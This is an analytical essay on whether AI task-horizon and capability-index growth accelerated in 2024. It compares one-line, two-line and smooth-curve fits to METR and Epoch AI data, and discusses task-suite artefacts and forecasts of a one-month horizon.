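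## The claim that task horizons began doubling faster in 2024

The claim about time horizons rests on measurements, because outsiders can test what a closed model does even though they can only estimate how much compute was used to train it. But it draws on far fewer models than the compute trends do. Kwa and colleagues first raised the possibility of a speed-up in March 2025, and Epoch AI later reported one in both METR's data and its own index of benchmark scores.

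### The original finding

Kwa and colleagues fitted one exponential trend to 11 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 213 days. The trend explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

Kwa and colleagues added that growth in 2024 and early 2025 might have been faster, because OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were above the long-run trend line. A fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days. But only six models were from 2024 or 2025, and they said that the gap was difficult to distinguish from noise.

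The faster rate would greatly change forecasts. Extending the long-run trend gave an 80% chance that AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Extending the 2024–2025 trend instead gave a 50% chance that it would do so in 2027 or early 2028.

Kwa and colleagues' robustness checks mostly concerned measurement. They changed the weights on groups of similar tasks, removed a set of eight-hour machine-learning tasks, added noise to the human times, and used only the best or worst human time for each task. They also gave models partial credit instead of a pass or fail. The recent models stayed above the line with partial credit, but Kwa and colleagues warned that this method probably overstates growth because longer tasks are more likely to offer partial credit. None of these checks adds models to the sample, so they provide little evidence about whether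 a few models landed above the line by chance.

The 104-day figure also depends on where the count starts. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of 9.2 minutes, barely longer than the 8.6 minutes of a GPT-4 version from November 2023. The horizon doubled every 107 days between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from the GPT-4 version instead gives a doubling time of 171 days, the lower end of the interval for the long-run trend.

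METR also put more work into some models than others. It ran most of them with a simple scaffold (the software that lets a model issue commands) in which the model proposes one action at a time. Because o1 struggled with tools, METR gave it a scaffold in which it proposed six actions, scored them and took the best. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on o1 and about as much on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The extra work could have raised these two models' horizons, which are among the six recent ones, but it would not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the line.

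Growth seemed even faster on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, where the horizon doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. Kwa and colleagues did not treat this figure as confirmation, because the benchmark relies on annotators' guesses of how long each fix takes, and the guesses were too low for the easiest bugs. When METR had people attempt four bugs labeled as taking under 15 minutes, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. This error shortens the horizons of weak models most, which makes growth look faster. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified and only 6-fold on METR's own tasks.

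They considered curves with more parameters but thought 11 models were too few to support them. They wrote that if growth stayed above the earlier rate, future work should use change-point analysis, which tests whether a trend has changed slope.

### One line or two

By the end of 2025, there were enough new models to test the claim. Epoch AI's list of horizons from METR's original task suite includes 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. Two lines that meet in October 2024 fit these models' horizons best, and the second line is 1.4 times as steep as the first. This matches the 40% speed-up that Epoch AI reported.

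The table gives the BIC for a one-line fit and a two-line fit, calculated from the base-2 logarithms of these values. A lower BIC is better, but only scores in the same row are comparable. Each of the other two rows changes one model.

| Models | BIC, one line | BIC, two lines | Advantage of two lines | Doubling time before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | −24.2 | −28.1 | 3.9 | 199 and 139 days |
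| With GPT-3.5 added | −22.1 | −23.8 | 1.7 | 196 and 136 days |
| Without Claude Opus 4.5 | −26.9 | −27.4 | 0.5 | 198 and 148 days |

Two lines fit better than one each time, and the size of the speed-up hardly changes, but the strength of the evidence depends on the release date used for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI's list dates the version that METR tested to September 2023, after GPT-4, so it doesn't count as a record. Kwa and colleagues used the original GPT-3.5's release date, March 2022, which makes it a record. It then lies so far below both the one-line and two-line fits that the advantage of two lines falls by more than half.

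Claude Opus 4.5 matters even more, because without it the two fits are practically tied. Its horizon was 289 minutes, with an interval from 109 to 1,225, while the previous record, set five days earlier, was 162 minutes. When the bend is near the end of a series, the second line can closely fit the last few points, and much of the apparent evidence for this bend comes from the last point.

The claim holds up better when models are deleted at random. Across thousands of refits, each dropping a random fifth of METR's record-setting models, two lines usually still have a better BIC than one, with the bend most often in early 2024. This shows that the result usually doesn't depend on any single model, but because each refit reuses most of the same points, it can't show what would happen with a new set of models.

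BIC also has a judgement built into it, because its formula fixes the penalty for extra parameters regardless of how plausible a break was beforehand. A more open method is to state the prior odds and multiply them by the ratio of the marginal likelihoods, which BIC approximates. A marginal likelihood is the probability of the data under one kind of trend, averaged over all its possible slopes and dates. A BIC advantage of 3.9 corresponds to a ratio of about 7 to 1 for two lines, so someone who started at 4 to 1 in favour of a single line would end at 1.8 to 1 in favour of two. If GPT-3.5 is included, the same person would still favour a single line, by about 1.7 to 1. The data are weak enough that a reasonable prior can decide the question.

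Korenblit, a data science student, carried out a fuller Bayesian analysis of METR's raw results that allowed for errors in the human times, and it also placed the bend in early 2024. Korenblit compared a two-line trend with a single line using stacking, which mixes the predictions of competing models in whatever proportions best predict held-out data. The two-line trend received 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". Assuming larger errors in the human times changed little. But the slope after the bend was more than seven times the slope before it, compared with 1.4 times in Epoch AI's fit, so the estimated size of the change depends heavily on the method.

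### Ten times a year

METR's revised task suite of January 2026 made the speed-up look much larger, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. The faster trend was based on six models in March 2025. A year later there were about twice as many, and more long tasks to test them on. Horizons that double every three and a half months grow almost 11-fold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original seven months, which is twice the speed on a logarithmic scale.

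The revised suite is weaker evidence of faster growth than it appears, because METR mostly used it to remeasure models that were already on the old chart. It does show that the faster growth was not limited to the original 170 tasks. The models released during 2025 are better evidence, because Kwa and colleagues suggested that growth might have sped up before most of those models existed.

Even if the speed-up is real, it may not last. Kwa and colleagues suggested that developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to act as agents. They thought this would more likely than not raise the growth rate above its 2019 to 2024 level, but said it could also be a one-time boost, with growth slowing once developers had made the easy gains.

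Cost is the main reason to expect the faster growth to end. Once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of training compute, developers can no longer cheaply multiply the compute they spend on it. If this argument is right, growth should fall back towards its old rate in 2026 or 2027.

Even a temporary speed-up would leave task horizons permanently above the old trend. If horizons doubled every three and a half months for two years, they would double 6.9 times, against 3.4 at the old rate. They would end up about 11 times as long as they would otherwise have been, a gain equal to two extra years of progress at the old rate. The speed-up would look like a change in slope while it was happening, but like a jump in level in the longer record.

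The compute record fits this explanation reasonably well, since the training compute of the largest models did not clearly grow faster in 2024. If horizons did begin to grow faster, developers must have been getting more out of each unit of training compute or using more compute to run the models. A new training method would have that effect, but so would a task suite on which further gains became easier at that point.

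Growth could also speed up again if AI automates AI research. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to automate a substantial part of this research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the time to a one-month horizon.

### The same date in benchmark scores

If models really began to improve faster, the change should show up outside METR's tasks. Single benchmarks are poor at showing it, because most go from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one scale with this model:

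score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the capability of the AI model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fit finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models. It does not use release dates, so it does not force progress to be steady or to speed up. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

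Ho and colleagues then fitted two connected lines to the capabilities of frontier models from 2023 onwards and estimated from the data that the trend changed in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. This was just short of the ratio of 2 that they had decided to count as an acceleration. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio dropped to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

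Their conversion to time horizons makes the two sets of results easier to compare. For models that METR had also tested, they found that

horizon in minutes ≈ e^(3.69C − 4.58)

which explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Applied to the two slopes, it gives a doubling time of 195 days before the break and 100 days after it. Those are close to the 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024 on METR's revised suite. The agreement is partly built in, since Ho and colleagues tuned the conversion to METR's earlier horizons, but a single straight conversion would not by itself create a bend.

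They also tested the detector on simulated models whose capability grew at a steady rate and then suddenly sped up. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of 30 invented benchmarks and ran the whole procedure on those scores. With moderate noise, the detector picked up a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up.

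The detector was quick partly because it was easily triggered. When the simulated growth rate never changed, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, a detection could multiply the odds of a real break by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, even if the detector never missed one. Ho and colleagues called their method ad hoc and recommended using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. The April 2024 break did not quite trigger even this sensitive detector.

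### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version of the same measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. To look for a break, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and used the 17 models that had set a record by December 2025. It tested 5,000 possible break dates, and 8 April 2024 left the smallest squared errors.

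The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. That is 1.85 times as fast, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% acceleration. Its 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so some speed-up is likely, but its size is uncertain. The BIC was 50.4 for one line and 47.0 for two, which Epoch AI converts to odds of 5.7 to 1 in favor of two lines. Two lines also had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 random resamples of the data.

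This is the best single piece of statistical evidence for the claim, but it is moderate. Someone who put the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of a single line before seeing it would end at 1.4 to 1 in favour of two lines. The analysis compared the two-line fit only with a straight line, not with a smooth curve. Epoch AI later addressed this gap by testing eight shapes.

The records behind the fit can also be read another way. GPT-4 was far ahead of earlier models when it came out in March 2023, and for about a year afterwards its rivals and successors barely improved on it. The table splits both series at GPT-4's release and at the April 2024 break, using the record at each date.

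| Period | ECI points a year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Run-up to GPT-4 | 13 | 115 days |
| GPT-4 to April 2024 | 1.4 | 580 days |
| April 2024 to November 2025 | 17 | 117 days |

In both series, growth before GPT-4 was nearly as fast as growth after the supposed break, measured from Google's GLaM in December 2021 for the ECI and from GPT-3.5 in March 2022 for the horizon. The slow rate before April 2024 averages this fast growth with a long pause, so the apparent acceleration could mark the end of the pause rather than the start of a faster trend.

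This reading has weaknesses too. Each figure depends on two models, and the dates were chosen with the pause in mind. The early values are also unreliable. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* advises caution with any estimate from before 2023, and GLaM's interval runs from 89 to 116. The fast growth after April 2024 has also lasted longer than the run-up to GPT-4 and includes many more models, so it is hard to explain as just catching up.

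A more recent update compares kinds of model instead of dates. Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The faster rate is close to the 15.5 points a year of the original fit, so it has continued in the newer data. According to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, so the published break comes from a method it has since replaced.

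### How independent the evidence is

The three results overlap heavily, so they confirm each other less than they seem to. The ECI uses the method of Ho and colleagues and much of the same data, so those two are close to being a single result. METR used separate tasks but tested many of the same models, so a few unusually good or bad releases would change the slope of all three series at about the same time.

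*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also suggests that a shared measurement artefact may explain the 2024 acceleration on both scales. The size of an ECI point, like that of an IQ point, comes from the statistical model rather than a natural unit. A rise from 130 to 140 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 120 to 130, and if the scale stretches in the range that models crossed in 2024, steady progress would look like a speed-up. Developers also shape their models to do well on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain.

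Ho and colleagues checked some of these possibilities. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. Benchmarks that developers advertise implied slightly higher capabilities than other benchmarks did, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences at least as large. These checks concern the scale as a whole, so they make a distortion around 2024 less likely but don't rule it out.

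### What the claim leaves open

The claim is about measured performance, mostly on software tasks and written tests. Kwa and colleagues pointed out that a program can score all their tasks automatically, that no task involves working with other agents, and that few tasks penalize a single mistake. They found similar progress on the tidier and messier halves of their suite up to 2024, but no task scored above 8 out of 16 on their list of real-world complications, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

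The published analyses also don't establish a cause. Kwa and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might explain the change, and the transcripts show the kind of improvement it might bring. Of 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, 12 failed because the model kept repeating an action that didn't work. Only 2 of 32 failed runs by o1 ended that way. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4, and a comparison of two models can't show what changed the trend.

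Epoch AI says only that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. It dates the break in the ECI to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, and the break in the horizon series to October, a month after, so the connection is uncertain.

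## Whether the data favour a break, a smooth curve or a single line

A smoothly accelerating curve can also fit the data better than a single line, so a better fit from two lines does not establish a break. Telling a break from a smooth curve is much harder than telling either from a single line. Suppose horizons double every 196 days for two years, then every 89 days for another two. On a log scale, a quadratic curve can stay within 0.28 doublings, or about 21%, of those two lines throughout. A single horizon is often uncertain by a factor of 2, so the measurements could hardly distinguish the two shapes. Two years after the data end, however, the quadratic would give a horizon about 27 times as long as the two lines would. With the smaller speed-up of 40% that Epoch AI reported, the largest gap within the data would be only about 7%.

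One way to rank the shapes is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score like BIC with a lighter penalty:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

A quadratic fits METR's record-setting horizons much better than a single line, but two lines have the lowest AIC of the three, which favours a break. The best breakpoints are in March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon. AIC adds 2 points per parameter, compared with ln n for BIC (2.7 with 15 models), and this penalty is too weak for small samples. The standard correction would add about 2.7 points more to the AIC of two lines than to that of the quadratic, enough to reverse a narrow lead.

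The breakpoint is also less precise than it looks. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* reports refits that each left out a fifth of the models. Half of the resulting breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, and only about one in twenty came after 11 May. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, near the end of the pause that followed GPT-4. A two-line fit will tend to bend there even if the underlying growth is smooth.

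### Eight curves on four measures

An April 2026 study by Epoch AI compared the shapes by how well they predicted the capabilities of later models. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on the revised suite, and two indices built for the study. One index combines several mathematics benchmarks, including the very difficult FrontierMath. The other is based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

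The study fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Formula | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Steady |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Can jump and change slope |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet if BIC is lower | Can change slope |
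| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Accelerates slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Accelerates at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Speeds up in proportion to its own rate |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

For METR's horizons, which enter as logarithms, the exponential curve means that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

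Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways. The first kept only models that set a record on release, and the second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, one by holding the best score flat until the next record and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The straight-line version guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress.

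The expanding-window test started later for the other measures than for the horizons. Its first training period ended in June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. To check whether the winning curve depended on a few points, the study dropped single observations or, for the daily series, blocks of 10% of the data. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials also counted as one of the best.

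Three of the four measures showed acceleration since 2023 under all four ways of preparing the data. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models worked best. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. A single line fitted best on the fourth measure, but that measure, WeirdML, had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

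This is better evidence for acceleration than a good fit to past data, but it does not establish the shape of the trend. Several other accelerating curves also performed well on each of the three measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have put the most effort into training their models. The mathematics index and the ECI probably share some scores, so they are not fully independent.

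The reasoning split also has an advantage over the other curves because it uses each model's type as well as its date. There were no reasoning models to fit until September 2024, so the split could not have predicted the change, whereas a smoothly accelerating curve could have in principle. The split's success therefore shows that separate lines describe the two kinds of model well once both exist, but not that a forecaster in early 2024 should have expected a break.

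### A jump as well as a bend

OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. In Epoch AI's update, which uses ECI scores from September 2026, the fitted line for reasoning models is at 137.3 on that date and the line for other models is at 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

The same scores can be used to compare a break directly with a smooth curve. Eighteen of them were overall records when set, from GPT-4's in March 2023 to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The table shows least-squares fits to those 18 scores, with the date of a break counted as a parameter.

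| Shape | Sum of squared errors | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 167 | 45.8 |
| Quadratic | 89 | 37.5 |
| Two lines that meet | 31 | 21.3 |
| Two separate lines, the second starting in September 2024 | 19 | 15.7 |

Both kinds of break do much better than the quadratic, which bends too gently to follow both the pause after GPT-4 and the climb of more than 12 points between June and December 2024. From September 2024 onwards, the records stay close to a straight line, and adding curvature to that stretch raises its BIC by about 1.

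But most of the evidence for a slower trend before 2024 comes from GPT-4 alone. When the two lines are required to meet, the best fit has only GPT-4 on the first line. Without GPT-4, the BIC advantage of two separate lines over a single line shrinks from 30 points to 4, and the best quadratic bends slightly downwards. The ECI therefore gives little support to smooth acceleration, but how much growth sped up depends on whether GPT-4's early lead belongs in the trend. GPT-4's score is also less certain than most later record scores, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

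### Four trends that fit the newer horizons

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) reanalysed METR's revised data using Bayesian methods and found no clear best fit among four trends in ability: linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating (levelling off at a ceiling). Unlike METR, Moss estimated the trend, the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together.

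In this analysis, a task's difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it, but tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Models' abilities follow one of the four trends over time, with a random deviation for each model.

All four trends fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about 6 points, and all four had a Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, of 0.067. Under the linear trend, horizons doubled every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), or about 131 days, which matches METR's own figure for the period since 2023. Moss warned that the intervals were too narrow because the analysis treated the human task times as exact.

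This result is consistent with a break in early 2024, because most of the data come from after it. The models' average release date was September 2024, and the latest, GPT-5.2, came out in December 2025. If growth switched to a faster steady rate in early 2024, a straight line should fit the later models well.

The comparison is also a weak test of the trend's shape. Each AI model's ability can deviate from the trend, so its estimate depends mostly on the model's results on other tasks, whichever trend the analyst chooses. A poor trend would worsen predictions more for models outside the data, and an expanding-window test measures how accurate those predictions are.

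Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the measurements go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then added the older models in an appendix and found a visible kink that a single smooth trend fit poorly, although the four scores still differed by only about 3 points. Moss did not fit two lines, because the calculations took too long. Korenblit later fitted them and found only slight support for two lines over one.

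### Curves that level off

The saturating trend fitted as well as the others and gives the most different forecast. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes a fuller case for a plateau. It fits an S-shaped curve to the task horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is 6 June 2025, after which the horizon grows by fewer minutes each month. Its mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

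That difference is weak evidence about which shape is right, because Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes rather than logarithms. A 10% error on a 162-minute horizon counts about 350 times as much as a 10% error on an 8.6-minute one, so the last few models dominate the result. They also chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR fitted its line to minimise the error in logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two were not directly comparable and said that continued exponential growth was plausible.

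Later measurements contradict this particular curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The longest horizon in the data used to fit it was 162 minutes, five months after the inflection, so the ceiling could not be much above five and a half hours. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours.

Ge and colleagues' second proposal, which is harder to dismiss, treats the horizon as the product of a model's basic ability and its reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They estimated inflection points in November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They also proved that a product of such curves grows roughly exponentially until the last curve flattens, if the inflection points are evenly spaced.

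The reasoning factor applies only to reasoning models, so it raises the horizon immediately and then adds further growth. Epoch AI's reasoning split also combines a jump with a steeper slope. Unlike in Epoch's split, growth would later slow as the reasoning factor flattened, unless another new technique replaced it. Horizons since June 2026 could test this, but METR's current tasks give unreliable readings above 16 hours.

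### What the choice costs a forecast

The trend shapes that are similar over the past give quite different dates for future milestones. The table shows Moss's estimates of when the 50% horizon would reach two lengths, with 95% intervals in brackets. The saturating trend almost never reaches either length.

| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
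| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

Replacing the linear trend with a quadratic one makes the projected date for a one-month horizon 10 months earlier and the date for a 125-year horizon more than two and a half years earlier. The intervals for these dates overlap, but each is calculated as if its own trend were correct, so none includes the uncertainty about the trend's shape.

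The forecast also depends on the required success rate. At 80%, the linear trend reaches one month in February 2029 for a task of average difficulty for its length, but not until October 2030 for a task drawn at random from those of the same length, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. Moss first argued that METR's 80% horizons overstated ability about tenfold, assuming that METR measured success on average tasks. Moss withdrew that assumption after Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition. The estimates still differ widely. For what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's were about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, judged that more complex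 models were relatively unlikely to move METR's estimates outside their intervals.

Even without any curvature, the choice of period changes the forecast. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours takes

log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings.

The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and extends three straight-line trends from METR's revised task suite. The 95% intervals come from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models AI-driven research. The paper uses the 131-day doubling time because it comes from a period that better matches when AI systems have worked on research tasks.

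| Period of the trend | Doubling time in days | Days needed | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 (162 to 223) | 745 (615 to 847) | February 2028 (October 2027 to June 2028) |
| Since 2023 | 131 (107 to 161) | 498 (406 to 612) | June 2027 (March to October 2027) |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 338 | January 2027 |

The slowest and fastest lines give dates 13 months apart. An error in the starting horizon matters less. If Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon were 6 hours instead of 12, each date would be one doubling time later, or 3 to 6.5 months. These dates are not directly comparable with Moss's because Moss did not say how many hours make up a month. Reaching a calendar month of about 730 hours would take 2.1 more doublings than reaching a working month of 167 hours, or about nine months more at Moss's rate.

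Forecasts become far more sensitive if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, thought there was a good argument that this would eventually happen, since an AI able to do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks. If the first doubling takes d days and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, the horizon becomes infinite after

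d + dr + dr² + … = d/(1 − r) days.

With d = 131, the wait is about 7.2 years if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last and 3.6 years if it is 10% shorter. Kwa noted that changing the corresponding parameter in a forecasting model by the research group AI Futures could move the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The horizon data provide almost no information about how much the doubling time shrinks with each doubling. Moss tried a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date, and the data barely shifted the estimate of that date from the starting assumption. After four more doublings, the next would take 107 days if each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, and 86 days if each took 10% less. That 21-day difference is less than half the width of the interval around the current doubling-time estimate of 131 days.

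## The view that the 2024 speed-up comes from the task suite

In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis questions the vertical scale that any dispute over the best-fitting curve takes for granted. He argues that METR joined two sets of tasks that respond differently to the same improvement in a model. Steady progress would then appear to speed up once models had mastered the first set and moved on to the second.

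### How the suite fits together

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a later version of METR's original paper, describes the three sets in the 170-task suite.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data between two formats |
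| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Write a fast program for a graphics chip |

METR wrote the short SWAA tasks because models from before 2023 fail almost all longer tasks. The early part of the horizon trend therefore depends on SWAA, and the later part mostly on HCAST. Few tasks fall between the two sets in length, since SWAA concentrates on tasks of 2 to 15 seconds and HCAST on tasks of more than 4 minutes. METR also timed people differently on the two sets. For SWAA, its own staff used a web app that started the clock after they had read the general instructions. For HCAST, it timed outside professionals, who often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time on 5 to 15 minute tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit.

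Lewis argues that HCAST has higher discrimination than SWAA, meaning that success on its tasks rises more sharply with a model's ability. One reason is that a long task is a chain of short steps. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from about 60% (0.95^10) to about 90% (0.99^10). Guessing probably widens the difference in discrimination, because three of the five kinds of SWAA task are multiple choice and even a very weak model gets some of them right.

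He also points out that METR's method can lower a model's 50% horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few short tasks, and changing those failures to successes lowers its horizon by about 25%. METR fits one S-shaped curve to all of a model's results, and failures on short tasks flatten that curve. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

### A bend from steady progress

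A model's horizon depends almost entirely on its total score on the suite. Lewis found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of score, and that SWAA makes up roughly the easiest 25% of the total.

Suppose a model's true ability rises by 10 points every year. Each year's gain adds 6 percentage points to its score on the short set and 12 on the long set, which discriminates twice as sharply between ability levels.

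| Year | Ability | Total score | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13% | 1 minute |
| 1 | 10 | 19% | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 30 | 37% | 16 minutes |
| 4 | 40 | 49% | 64 minutes |
| 5 | 50 | 61% | 256 minutes |

The doubling time drops from 12 months to 6 in year 2, when the score passes 25%, even though ability improves at a constant rate throughout. An analyst who saw only the horizons would report a clear trend break.

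The real effect should be smaller than in the example. In METR's data, the horizon gains more doublings per point of score below 25% than above it, because the suite has slightly too few short tasks for an even spread. If a doubling took only 4 points in the short set, the horizon in the example would double 1.5 times a year before the bend and twice a year after it, a speed-up of 33% instead of 100%.

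Sharper discrimination by individual HCAST tasks would not be enough to explain a bend. A task that discriminates more sharply has a steeper success curve, but making a curve steeper does not move its midpoint. If difficulty kept rising evenly with the logarithm of human time, the 50% point would therefore still advance at a steady rate. For a bend to appear, difficulty would also have to rise more slowly with task length in HCAST than in SWAA. The example in the table includes this condition, since its long set as a whole covers less ability for each doubling of task length.

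Even if the argument is right, it may not matter for every use of the trend. Someone who wants to know when AI will complete month-long software projects needs to know how fast the horizon is growing, whether or not some deeper ability is growing steadily. If real projects are also chains of steps, small gains in reliability make much longer projects possible. The argument is a stronger objection to the claim that AI research itself began to progress faster in 2024.

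### When models moved from the short tasks to the long ones

The boundary between task sets can explain a break in 2024 only if models crossed it around then. Based on the success rates that Kwa and colleagues report for each set, models crossed it earlier.

| Model | Release | Success on SWAA | Success on HCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 40% | Not given |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 65% | 0% |
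| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 98% | 23% |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 97% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 98% | 30% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 100% | 58% |
| o3 | April 2025 | Not given | 65% |

GPT-3.5, from March 2022, solved almost all of the tasks in the short set and very few in the long one, so it was at the boundary between the two sets. GPT-4 was well past that boundary a year later. A bend in the trend caused by the boundary should therefore appear in 2022 or early 2023, at least a year before the breaks that analysts have reported.

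Success also rose faster after GPT-4o in the HCAST column alone, where the boundary between SWAA and HCAST can't be the cause. It rose by 7 percentage points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by 35 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3. Part of this difference comes from the pause after GPT-4, which may have been unusual.

The short tasks can still affect later horizons through the slope of the fitted curve, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6, but that effect is too small to produce the break. A doubling time of 89 days implies 8.6 doublings between the start of 2024 and the release of Claude Opus 4.6. A 25% cut in the last horizon would remove 0.4 of a doubling and lengthen the doubling time to about 94 days, even if none of the earlier horizons changed.

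### The same argument for the ECI

Lewis makes a similar argument about the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers released many new benchmarks from 2024 on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers were training models to reason. On average, the newer benchmarks have about 1.5 times the discrimination of those released before 2024.

The ECI combines many skills into one score, so its growth rate depends on which skills the benchmarks test. Suppose models gained 5 points a year in factual recall and 16 in reasoning, and neither rate changed in 2024. An index that gave reasoning a weight of 30% would rise by 8.3 points a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for the period before April 2024. The weight on reasoning would have to rise to about 95% for the index to grow by 15.5 points a year, Epoch AI's figure for the period after that. Under these assumptions, a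 moderate change in the mix of benchmarks would explain only part of the acceleration.

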